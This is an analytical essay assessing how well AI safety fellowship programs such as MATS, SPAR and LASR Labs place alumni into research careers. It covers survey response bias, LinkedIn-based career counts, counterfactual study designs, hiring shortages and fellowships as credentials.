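Programs also publish the share of participants who produced research. This share should be easier to check than employment because anyone can look up a publication, but programs define publication in different ways. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on the website LessWrong. The share for all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the nonrespondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. MATS reported that about 75% of participants in its 2024 extension had published results, counting papers, blog posts and codebases.

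In the summary of its retrospective, MATS wrote that conferences had accepted 57% of the extension's published work, which would be about 43% of the fellows if each had one result. But later in the retrospective, it wrote that 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts produced papers. A paper can be a preprint that no reviewer has approved, so this figure is not comparable with the 57%. Every team at LASR Labs writes a paper, so almost every participant becomes an author, and a publication rate would be a poor measure of individual participants. LASR instead reports where its papers appeared, including three at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of the most selective in machine learning.

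By January 2026, MATS fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40, meaning 40 of the papers had at least 40 citations each. These totals show that other researchers use the work, but they also grow with a program's age and size, so they cannot be used to compare MATS with a smaller fellowship.

### Counting careers from outside

Christopher Clay collected his own data for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* instead of relying on the programs. He found the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. The largest groups were from MATS (218), GovAI (118), ERA (84), Pivotal (67) and Talos (62). The others were from Apart Labs, PIBBSS, the journalism fellowship Tarbell, and IAPS, which works on AI policy. Some people attended more than one program, so a single job can count as a success for each program they attended.

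Clay extracted the career data with AI tools and judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He estimated that about 80% did, mostly at nonprofits. When a reader asked for his definition of AI safety work, he replied that he had no formal one, had produced the numbers quickly and "was eyeballing it a bit". He asked readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

Clay's estimate for all nine fellowships matched MATS's figure for itself, which he found encouraging, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods tend to miss the same people. Clay could find only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He found 218 MATS profiles, about half of the 446 alumni the program had by January 2026. People applying for safety jobs have good reason to list the fellowship, while those who returned to unrelated careers may leave it out. His data also include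 current participants, who are bound to look as if they work in AI safety. However, LinkedIn data cover people who ignore surveys, and profiles usually name an employer, which is harder to exaggerate than a description of one's own work.

Looking up the careers of everyone on a program's participant list avoids response bias, because people can't drop out of the results by not answering. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* used this approach for 101 participants from the camp's fourth to sixth editions, recording their involvement in AI safety research before and after the camp. Every program has such a list, and looking up a hundred people takes some days of work, though the researcher still has to decide what counts as AI safety.

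### Jobs at AI companies

One reader of Clay's post thought the most important question was how many alumni work at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, and in which roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. He offered to look into it more closely.

The estimate could be too high, because job titles often don't show what people do. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 report was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to work on Evan Hubinger's team, which deliberately trains models with dangerous flaws to study them. Someone who saw only that title on a profile could easily have counted this person in the 4.5%. The estimate could also be too low, since people who left safety research for a product team may be less likely to mention a safety fellowship. Clay did not publish a figure for alumni on the companies'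 safety teams, which the reader had also wanted.

MATS generally counts safety jobs at frontier companies as alignment work. In reply to a reader of its 2024 report, MATS said that alumni on company safety teams had mostly chosen the alignment and control category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. Most fellows in the 2024 extension had wanted to join a frontier company, and MATS wrote in its review that it regretted finding "no clear successes" among those who had planned to. MATS and most of its fellows therefore see a job at one of these companies as a good outcome.

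The argument for this view is that the companies build the models, so someone inside them has to test the models, design safeguards and argue about whether to release them. Outsiders, including the companies' own fellows, mostly work with public tools. The alumnus who was joining Anthropic hoped the team's research would inform the company's safety policies, and also wanted experience with advanced models. Safety researchers who refuse such jobs on principle give up most of their chance to influence the systems they worry about.

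Others consider these jobs harmful. The reader who asked Clay for the figures described the companies as "the ones creating the risks". On this view, a talented employee helps a company even from its safety team, because a model that follows instructions and avoids embarrassing mistakes is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more powerful models. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots commercially useful. In the discussion of the 2026 audit, Kidd acknowledged serious disagreement about whether the technique has been good or bad for AI safety. People can also move from a safety team to a product team without changing employers, and a placement rate based on employer would not show the move.

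Clay's two estimates roughly indicate the scale of the narrower dispute, over jobs outside the safety teams. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety and 4.5% have other roles at frontier companies, there are about 18 safety workers for each alumnus in one of those other roles. On these numbers, the fellowships do harm overall only if one such employee does more damage than 18 safety workers can make up for. Some of the 4.5% may work in security or operations and contribute little to making models more powerful, which weakens the case for harm.

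The calculation does not help someone who also objects to the companies' safety teams. They would need to move alumni on those teams from the 80% to the other side of the ratio, and no program in this section has published a reliable count of them. If a quarter of all alumni worked on such teams, the ratio would fall from 18 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. MATS could probably publish this count with little extra work, since its 2025 survey already recorded alumni's type of employer.

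## Whether the programs cause the careers they count

A placement rate shows where alumni work, but not whether they would be working there anyway. MATS accepted about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026, and people that able and interested in the subject might have reached the same jobs by another route. The most direct way to estimate what fellows would have done without a program is to look at similar people who did not take part.

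None of the 17 programs in the 2026 audit had published such a comparison. They included MATS, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, ERA, Talos, AI Safety Camp and the Astra and Anthropic fellowships. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, carried out the audit. She used AI to find the programs' claims about themselves and then checked each figure against the live page.

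| Practice | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

The first row is the hardest to excuse, because these programs reject most of their applicants, usually score them, and keep their contact details. But the audit counts only published evidence, and some evidence is private. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to release an assessment it had previously used only in funding applications. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good intends to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

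Thomas-Walters also found that the programs with the most money tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it, including the least favorable estimate. BlueDot has raised $35 million and reports a 25% placement rate without explaining how it was calculated. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect. He argued that the camp paid for an assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had little reason to do the same.

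Kidd is probably right about the cause, but his explanation confirms the pattern. If programs publish evidence mainly when they cannot raise money, their funders are not asking them to publish it. His better point is that MATS, the best-funded of these programs, shares a good deal of data, which makes it a large exception.

### When a placement adds someone to the field

Suppose a fellow finishes a program and gets a research job at a nonprofit. Thomas-Walters argues that the field has grown only if the fellow would not have got the job without the program and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

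A placement adds something only if the person would not have entered the field without the program and the employer would not have found an equally good hire, so the share that counts can be small. In an invented example, 100 alumni hold safety jobs, and 40 of them would never have entered the field on their own. If employers would have found an equally good hire for 70% of the jobs, and the two conditions are independent, only 12 of the 100 placements add anything. The real numbers could be much better or worse, and the placement rate would be the same in either case.

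This way of counting is somewhat too strict. A hire who is slightly better than the runner-up is worth something, and a program that gets someone into the right job a year sooner has helped even if they would have arrived eventually. This method also treats the number of jobs as fixed. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he founded, would not exist without the program. If so, MATS is partly responsible for every job there. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organization or research team, so a fair part of its impact could come through founders.

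Programs have collected some evidence on whether their alumni would have entered the field anyway, but almost none on whether someone else would have done the job equally well. Thomas-Walters found one organization, 80,000 Hours, that came close to addressing the second question. It reported 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. She suggests that programs ask the hiring manager, at the time of hire, who else was a finalist and what the organization would have done if this candidate had not applied. This takes one short conversation per placement and gives better evidence than a guess two years later.

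### What participants say would have happened

Programs that mention their counterfactual impact ask participants about it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and because MATS combined the two, the figure doesn't show how many respondents chose "probably." MATS also reports that 10% of alumni said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organization, thought his group's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

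Most people cannot reliably say how a year of their life would have gone if they had chosen differently. Former fellows may also feel grateful to the program, or have forgotten the other applications they had open at the time. Still, they know their own plans best, and a founder like Hobbhahn may be right about what he would have done without the program.

Thomas-Walters thought the most telling fact in MATS's data was that 30% of alumni, by her figure, said they would have come without a stipend (35% in the survey about pay). She argues that people that motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research without MATS, so the program may be taking credit for outcomes that come from whom it selects. This is a good reason for doubt, but being willing to work unpaid does not get anyone a mentor. MATS's defenders describe the realistic alternative as applying for a grant,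 moving to a research hub and hoping that a senior researcher answers emails. Even a very motivated person could spend a year on that without success.

Wider surveys have the same weakness. Coefficient Giving asked several hundred people in the field how they had chosen their path, and over 60% cited a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors, according to 80,000 Hours. (Fieldbuilding is work to bring people into a field and organize it, including entry programs.) *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, concludes from such surveys and from individual conversations that past work of this kind has had large and predictable effects. But the survey covered only people who are now in the field, and someone who came in through a fellowship will naturally name it, even if a reading group or a friend would have brought them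 in a year later. Still, 60% is high enough that at least some of these projects probably had an effect.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which estimates an effect when a score decides who receives something. Suppose a program grades applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone at 80 or above. Applicants at 79 and 81 are about equally strong, and another reader could easily have ranked them in the opposite order, since first judgments of beginners seem to predict little. Which of them gets in is therefore almost a matter of chance.

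1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Find the outcome for applicants on both sides of the cutoff, mostly from public profiles, so that the result does not depend on who answers a survey.
3. Plot the outcome against the score, and fit one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. Both lines will probably slope upward, because stronger applicants do better whether or not they attend.
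4. Compare the two lines at the cutoff. If the lower one reaches 50% at a score of 80 and the upper one starts at 62%, the program raised the chance of a safety career by 12 points for applicants at the margin.

Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would credit the program with the head start its fellows already had. Regression discontinuity avoids this by using the admissions cutoff, but it fails if staff push favorites over the cutoff or if something else changes at the same score. It also needs many applicants close to the cutoff, and most cohorts are too small for that. Thomas-Walters would therefore pool several programs or, failing that, compare fellows with near-miss applicants.

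MATS's summer 2026 round is poorly suited to comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff, even though it had 2,200 applicants and used a numerical score to decide who reached the last stage. Reaching that stage did not guarantee a place, and MATS's own analysis found that the streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest tenths of the finalists. People just above the cutoff therefore ended up in nearly the same position as people just below it. Staff also blurred the cutoff by moving 118 extra people forward to fill out the streams' lists. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that the streams ranked 11% of them.

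Even under generous assumptions, comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would take a very large sample. Suppose 10% of those just above it got a place, nobody just below it did, and a place raised the chance of a safety career from 60% to 80%. Crossing the cutoff would then raise the chance by only 2 percentage points, and a study would need over 9,000 people on each side to detect that reliably.

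### Offers against the waiting list

MATS could compare the roughly 120 people who received an offer with the roughly 63 on the waiting list. Both groups had done well in a stream's selection process, but only those with offers had a place from the start. The table shows how often such a study would find a statistically significant difference (at the 5% level) if 80% of those with offers were in the field 18 months later. The last column assumes four rounds of the same size.

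| Waitlisted people in the field | Chance of detecting the difference, one round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 80% | almost certain |
| 65% | a little under 60% | almost certain |
| 70% | about 30% | over 80% |
| 75% | about 12% | about 33% |

One round would therefore be enough to find a large effect but would usually miss a moderate one. With these numbers, a gap of less than about 13 points would be inconclusive, so if the true effect is 10 points, a result can be significant only if it overestimates the effect. One commenter on the audit, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, feared that people would read an inconclusive result as proof that a program had failed. Another answered that failing to find an effect is not evidence of no effect, and that weak data can still inform a decision if the analyst reports a range of likely values.

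MATS now runs three programs a year, so it could collect four rounds of data by the summer of 2027, though the last outcomes would not be known until late 2028. Using past cohorts would be quicker, if MATS has saved the mentors' rankings for those cohorts.

Some people on the waiting list probably got in later, when others turned down their offers. Suppose 15 of the 63 did, and 80% of them went on to safety careers, against 60% of the remaining 48. The rate for the whole waitlisted group would then be 65%, and the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 15. Leaving those 15 out would bias the comparison, since the program presumably took the strongest first. The usual correction keeps everyone in the group where the first decision put them and divides the gap by the difference in attendance rates. If everyone with an offer came, that difference is 76 points, and 15 divided by 0.76 recovers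 the true 20. The correction removes the bias, but a study of one round would still detect the effect less than 60% of the time.

Other distortions are harder to remove. Mentors preferred the people who got offers, and some of the later difference will come from the qualities mentors saw in them. Comparing only the last person offered a place in each stream with the first person waitlisted there would reduce this problem but discard most of the sample. Rejected people may also get into Astra or a later MATS cohort. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-time ones, mainly because they were more likely to pass the earlier stages. With those people in the comparison group, the study would measure what MATS adds beyond the next-best program. That is a fair measure for MATS's funders, but it understates the effect of fellowships as a group.

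Rejection can discourage applicants from staying in the field. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, many organizations send every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they came to being accepted. If someone who was nearly accepted concludes that the field does not want them and leaves, comparing fellows with rejected applicants makes the fellowship look more effective, even though its own rejection prompted that person to leave. Being waitlisted probably discourages people less than being rejected outright, which is another reason to prefer waitlisted applicants as the comparison group.

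None of this is expensive. One commenter suggested paying each rejected applicant $50 to fill in a form. For the waiting list that comes to $3,150, about a thousandth of what the summer cohort's stipends and compute would cost. Applicants gave their details for admission, not research, so using them needs some legal care. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal basis, and adding a checkbox to future forms.

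### Kidd's case against waiting for proof

Kidd mainly replied that the audit judged MATS by the wrong goal. MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and it does not need to be the only reason they get there. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, compute and colleagues. Kidd added that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a job at UK AISI or Redwood Research.

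The last point is good evidence that fellows thought MATS was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show how long the next-best option would have taken. Thomas-Walters replied that speed makes the comparison easier, because anyone can look up the time until someone's first job in the field, for both fellows and near misses. That time is also more informative than a yes or no at 18 months. The alumni survey only modestly supports Kidd here. About a quarter of respondents said MATS had sped up their publication by a month or more, though others may have thought they would not have published at all.

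Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has conducted several detailed investigations into MATS's impact but has not published them. He suspected that Coefficient Giving's staff would do this better than outside evaluators, because judging the work takes a detailed understanding of AI safety research and because nobody can observe the final goal, a lower risk of catastrophe, in time. People in the field disagree even about whether some well-known techniques have helped.

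Several commenters were unconvinced. One wrote that grantmakers choose among the proposals they have, which is a different job from measuring what a program caused. Another thought that knowing what is good for AI safety and analyzing impact are separate skills, and that an evaluator can handle complicated goals if the funder states them before the study starts. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one, and said he would fund an independent evaluator himself if it were not a conflict of interest.

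Private evaluation also leaves applicants, other programs and smaller donors with nothing to check, which matters more when funding is concentrated. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* cites a 2024 report finding that two funders, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, supplied 80% of the money in the talent field, and an even larger share of the money for organizations that explicitly aim to help people have more impact through their careers. It also proposes standard indicators and suggests exploring an independent evaluation agency. Either could quickly become normal practice if these two funders asked for it.

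A commenter with a background in global health proposed the strongest test, choosing fellows at random from the best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. He regards mentors as MATS's main clients. They volunteer and choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them work with anyone else. The results that matter most to him, such as new organizations and leading roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear. He asked whether anyone could design a faster test, perhaps by having a panel of experts judge fellows' work at the end of the program.

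Supporters of random choice replied that the order of the top applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery among them would do little harm and would be fair if everyone knew the rules beforehand. Applicants who narrowly lost could get a certificate saying so. This argument is stronger for applicants near the bar than for the very best. Kidd's objection also applies only to random admission. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, the retrospective study doesn't make any cohort worse or require mentors to take anyone. But a program could run the study privately and publish only a good result, so another commenter wanted the definitions and analysis registered publicly in advance.

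A harder objection to near-miss studies is that they miss the strongest participants. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good explained that the group runs courses of about 15 people mostly for the best three, who he thinks have more impact than the other 12 together. A study of people near the cutoff can't measure a course's effect on those three, because nobody comparable to them gets rejected. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to reach the field on their own, so a program may make its biggest difference for applicants near the cutoff. That answer works for whether someone enters the field, but less well if a fellowship changes what an outstanding person does there, for instance by introducing future co-founders to each other. Interviews with the founders and with people who knew them at the time are probably the best evidence anyone will get of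 that effect.

### Which workers the field lacks

Whether an employer could have hired someone equally good depends on how many such people there are. Weronika Żurek reviewed what organizations had written about hiring up to April 2026, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year. MATS's retrospective put the whole technical field at about 500 researchers in early 2024. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the field has since grown and some people attend several programs, but junior researchers do not look scarce. The shortages Żurek found were among senior researchers, experienced operations staff, fieldbuilders and grantmakers.

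Her estimate comes from research she had not yet published, and she had been in the field for four months. She warns that much of the evidence ultimately comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. She was also unsure about policy work, where hardly anyone publishes their hiring needs.

A comment on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes organizations that receive 300 to 500 applications for a job, hire the top candidate and turn away many similar people, some of whom later give up and work in another field. If that is typical, a program that supplies one more good candidate mostly changes who gets the job.

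Yet employers complain that they cannot find people. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, a grantmaker's argument from 2025, describes key institutions competing ruthlessly for a small pool of productive people who already know the field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations hire only people who can work almost alone, because supervisors are scarce. Hundreds of people can therefore apply for a post without one of them meeting that standard.

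Fellowships could therefore satisfy both of Thomas-Walters's conditions. If a program turns a beginner who needs supervision into a researcher who doesn't, an employer may fill a job that would have stayed empty. The interviewees were not sure that programs do this. Some said a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision, and they wanted longer observation.

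The same interviewees expected AI to make the problem worse for beginners. AI agents already write much of the code at some companies, and senior engineers use them better because they notice badly designed output, while juniors tend to accept it. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and would value research taste and judgment more. MATS has not formally checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report, but John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, thought they had been right in direction.

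Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagreed about how programs should respond to this. One, who expects AI to overtake human experts around 2028, would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that very little of people's impact in AI safety comes through their research, and that newcomers can use AI models to make up for missing experience.

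Clay, who compiled the alumni data on nine fellowships, argued in 2025 that the whole system was over-optimized for researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. He cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. He wrote that organizations choose managers and advocates from people selected for research ability, because research fellowships are the usual way to show commitment.

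To illustrate the bias, Clay compared a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager with an experienced manager from a technology company, and suggested that employers would wrongly favor the fellow. A commenter with long hiring experience said he would also pick the fellow, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. Clay replied that this had changed his mind. His broader complaint still applies to the many jobs in operations, communications and government that do not involve deciding which experiments to run. MATS's autumn 2026 track for founders is a small step toward addressing this.

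Grantmaking is the clearest case of a job that would otherwise have gone unfilled. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually go unspent. A program that produced one additional grantmaker could therefore do more for the field than one that placed several junior researchers in competitive jobs. However, few programs try to produce grantmakers, and funders disagree about how much experience the work requires.

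For other roles, organizations could test for a shortage with records they already have, such as how long vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise jobs and why searches failed. Thomas-Walters had seen no public test of this kind and asked readers with hiring data to send it to her.

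## Fellowships as credentials

An organization with 300 applicants for one research job can't test them all, and many have little finished work to show. If an applicant has been a MATS fellow, that is useful evidence even if they learned nothing there, because MATS assessed them and turned many others away. A fellowship can therefore help a career by adding skill, through months of supervised research, or by certifying skill the fellow already had.

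Economists describe this kind of certification as signaling, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on education. In Spence's model, employers can see whether applicants have a degree but not how able they are. Studying takes less effort for able people. If a degree is hard enough to get, the higher wage is worth the effort only for them, so only they get one. Employers are then right to pay graduates more, even if the graduates learned nothing useful at college.

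A fellowship program does most of the sorting itself, so admission is more like an exam result than like the degree in Spence's model. Applying still takes time, and *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports 35 to 40 hours of work on a successful application for autumn 2026. But the strength of the signal depends mainly on how selective the program is, and MATS went from admitting a third of its applicants in summer 2022 to about one in 18 in summer 2026. Even allowing for the easier application form, a place is probably stronger evidence of ability now than it was in 2022, whether or not the teaching has improved.

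### What skill and signaling predict

Suppose a program admits 60 people, and the 61st-ranked applicant is as good as the 60th. If the fellowship only adds skill, the 60th will do better research afterward, so employers will prefer them. If it only certifies skill, the two stay equally good, but the 60th gets the interviews. In both cases, more fellows than narrowly rejected applicants end up in safety jobs. A near-miss study that counts jobs, like the one Thomas-Walters proposed, could therefore show that a program changes careers without showing how. Other comparisons could separate the two explanations.

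| Comparison | If the program only adds skill | If it only certifies skill |
|---|---|---|
| Research by fellows and near misses, graded without names | Fellows do better | No difference |
| Interview invitations for equally good work | No difference | Fellows get more |
| People who won a place but went elsewhere | They do no better than near misses | They do as well as fellows, if employers know about the offer |

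Most programs probably both build skills and provide a credential. The balance matters because new skills benefit the whole field, while a credential alone mostly affects which of two equally good candidates gets a job.

Evidence from research grants suggests that the effect of a pure signal can grow over time, even as near misses build records of their own. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) as an example of a near-miss design. Their study of early-career grants in the Netherlands found that applicants just above the funding line won more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it. They found no evidence that better work done with the first grant explained the gap. Part of the gap arose because those below the line applied for later grants less often.

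### What alumni say MATS gave them

MATS's alumni survey of the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents in total, also asked what the program had done for them. According to the table in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from MATS staff. According to the written summary, connections and the résumé dominate and alumni named skill less often, but the table is the better guide, and skill comes first there.

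Skill received only two more mentions than the résumé, though, and a mentor's reference is also a kind of credential. The résumé and the reference have 51 mentions together, but if respondents could choose several answers, some may have named both, so between 30 and 51 people credited a credential. By the same reasoning, between 32 and 45 credited skill or staff support. These ranges overlap, so the survey doesn't show that either mechanism is clearly more important.

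Alumni are also poorly placed to judge how much the credential helped them. They rarely learn why an employer picked them, and it is more pleasant to credit their own improvement than a stronger résumé. Many were recent fellows who had not yet had much chance to find out how much the MATS name helped in a job search.

In MATS's 2024 survey, about 39 of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how the program had helped them in those rounds, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them legible career capital, meaning evidence of ability that a stranger can easily interpret. Another 8% said it had made no contribution.

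Some benefits of a fellowship serve as both training and credentials. One alumnus credited a job in alignment to the skills and the workshop paper that came out of MATS. Writing the paper was practice, and the finished paper gave employers evidence of the alumnus's ability. The skills are also fairly specific to alignment research. A former machine-learning engineer told MATS they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

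### References and repeat applications

In late 2025, MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, who trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations because "every professor says their students are brilliant". By this account, a mentor's endorsement is the most valuable credential a fellow can gain, and the program's name matters less.

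Some organizations wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers would then learn how fellows performed during the program, rather than only how they looked at admission. But when MATS collected separate grades from mentors, one general impression accounted for most of the variation, so a longer form may not give an employer much more information than a single sentence from someone they trust.

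Applicants with references from inside the field also do better in MATS's own admissions. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, part of the unsigned working analysis, used an AI tool to sort the referees of summer 2026 applicants into types. Of the 2,203 applicants, 250 had a referee at an AI safety organization. Streams ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, so they made up 11% of applicants but 26% of those ranked. No other type of referee came with as large an advantage. Streams ranked 11.3% of applicants who had a referee from academic AI and machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those who didn't.

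These comparisons are unadjusted, and someone with a referee at a safety organization has usually worked in the field already. Among the 791 finalists on the empirical track, this kind of reference alone had an AUC of 0.57, only a little better than chance. Everything MATS recorded about the number and type of references had an AUC of 0.63 combined.

The advantage was much smaller once fellows were in the program. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9.0, mentors gave an average of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organization and 7.31 to the other 54. The reference did not improve predictions of mentor ratings beyond the scores that human reviewers had already given the application. These results come from only one cohort, and fellows admitted without an insider's support may have had other strengths. Still, the reference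 is probably informative, but the rest of the application contains most of the same information. MATS nevertheless recommends showing the reference to mentors more prominently, which risks counting the same advantage twice.

In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of earlier AI safety activities predicted applicants' ranking barely better than chance (AUC 0.525) and added nothing to the composite score, which suggests that credentials did not dominate admissions. The count is a crude measure, because a weekend course adds as much to it as a serious research project. MATS could not easily build a better one, because a fault in the application form had swapped the panels where applicants gave details of their courses and their research programs. It is therefore still unclear whether a place at SPAR or ARENA helps someone get into MATS.

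*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an application for summer 2024 that led to interviews with twelve mentors and offers from five. The applicant recalls that the mentors cared about particular projects, mostly a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They asked little about software engineering or a survey paper. The mentors could judge the projects for themselves, though having worked at METR surely helped too.

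Streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the rest, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. MATS attributes this gap mostly to the early stages, but its figures only partly support that. Returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely as newcomers to reach the empirical streams (49% compared with 31%). Once there, they were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked (25.9% compared with 14.6%), so the last stage contributed at least as much as the early ones.

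The two groups of finalists had almost the same average composite score, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors must have seen something the composite didn't measure. Returning applicants may have gained experience since their rejection, learned what to put on the form, or come close to acceptance the first time. MATS did not record which cohort they had applied to or how far they had got in the selection process, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

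### From one program to the next

The usual advice to newcomers is to take an introductory course such as BlueDot's, do an unpaid part-time project through SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and then apply for a paid fellowship. The course gives them enough background to choose a project, and the project gives them research to show in their fellowship application and a mentor in the field who can write a reference.

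*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one student's progress from SPAR to paid programs. SPAR, which the student says accepted about 18% of applicants that round, first rejected the student. Two mentors who had interviewed the student were surprised and got in touch, and SPAR then offered a place. The student later won paid places at Astra and ERA, and withdrew from LASR Labs before the final interview. Applying to seven programs took about 60 hours. The MATS application took 22 hours and did not lead to an offer, while ERA's took three and a half.

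MATS and Astra accepted the same references and the same coding test. This saved applicants and referees time, but it made the programs' judgments less independent, because one poor test result or lukewarm reference could count against an applicant at both.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses Clay's LinkedIn data on 647 people from nine programs. Of those people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The table gives the figures for the five largest programs, and a few people are counted in both columns.

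| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

ERA seems to lead to other fellowships, while MATS more often comes last. The strongest links were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. MATS shared nine people with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA.

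The ladder is not compulsory, since seven out of eight people had no earlier fellowship on their profile. The true share who climbed it is probably higher than one in eight because, as Clay notes, people are less likely to list the junior programs on LinkedIn. The figures for later fellowships are also too low for any program with many current or recent fellows, who have not had time to do another. This probably explains part of the low 6.9% for MATS, which has grown quickly.

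Clay thought it did not "feel enormously efficient" that over a tenth of fellows went on to another program at a similar level. A commenter replied that a fellowship is career-transition funding with mentorship attached, and that some people need three months of it and others six. This is a convincing defense of the extra time, since two 12-week fellowships take less time than one at MATS with its shortest extension, which most fellows now take. It is less convincing if the second fellowship mainly improves a résumé that was already good enough, because the repeat fellow then takes a mentor away from a newcomer. The data can't show how often this happens, but programs could find out by asking repeat fellows what jobs they applied for in between.

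### What credentials make easier, and for whom

The best argument for credentials is that they save employers work. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a commenter compared a place on a competitive program to a degree from a prestigious university or a job at a big technology company, and said such credentials help organizations with few recruiting staff. Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service, even if a program caused no extra placements. She suggested measuring the value of that service by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

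*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with people trying to enter the field and people who hire for it, reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects role. Reviewing each application for five minutes would take about 56 hours. The article also cites estimates as low as 30 seconds per résumé, and at that speed a name the reader recognizes matters a lot.

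Fellowships also give people without a doctorate a way to show that they can do research. MATS reports that the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents to the 2024 survey, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. The applicant who got into an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026 gave up a master's program in machine learning because MATS seemed a faster way into the field. But this applicant already had three research papers and an internship at a large technology company, and suspected that having a well-known coauthor had helped. To some extent, then, a fellowship turns existing credentials into one that AI safety employers recognize.

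People with long careers elsewhere can find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the hiring side described tests of applicants' values that rewarded going to the right events, taking part in known programs and using the right vocabulary. Three organizations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Most of the job seekers the article covers came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented, but this doesn't affect the accounts from the hiring side.

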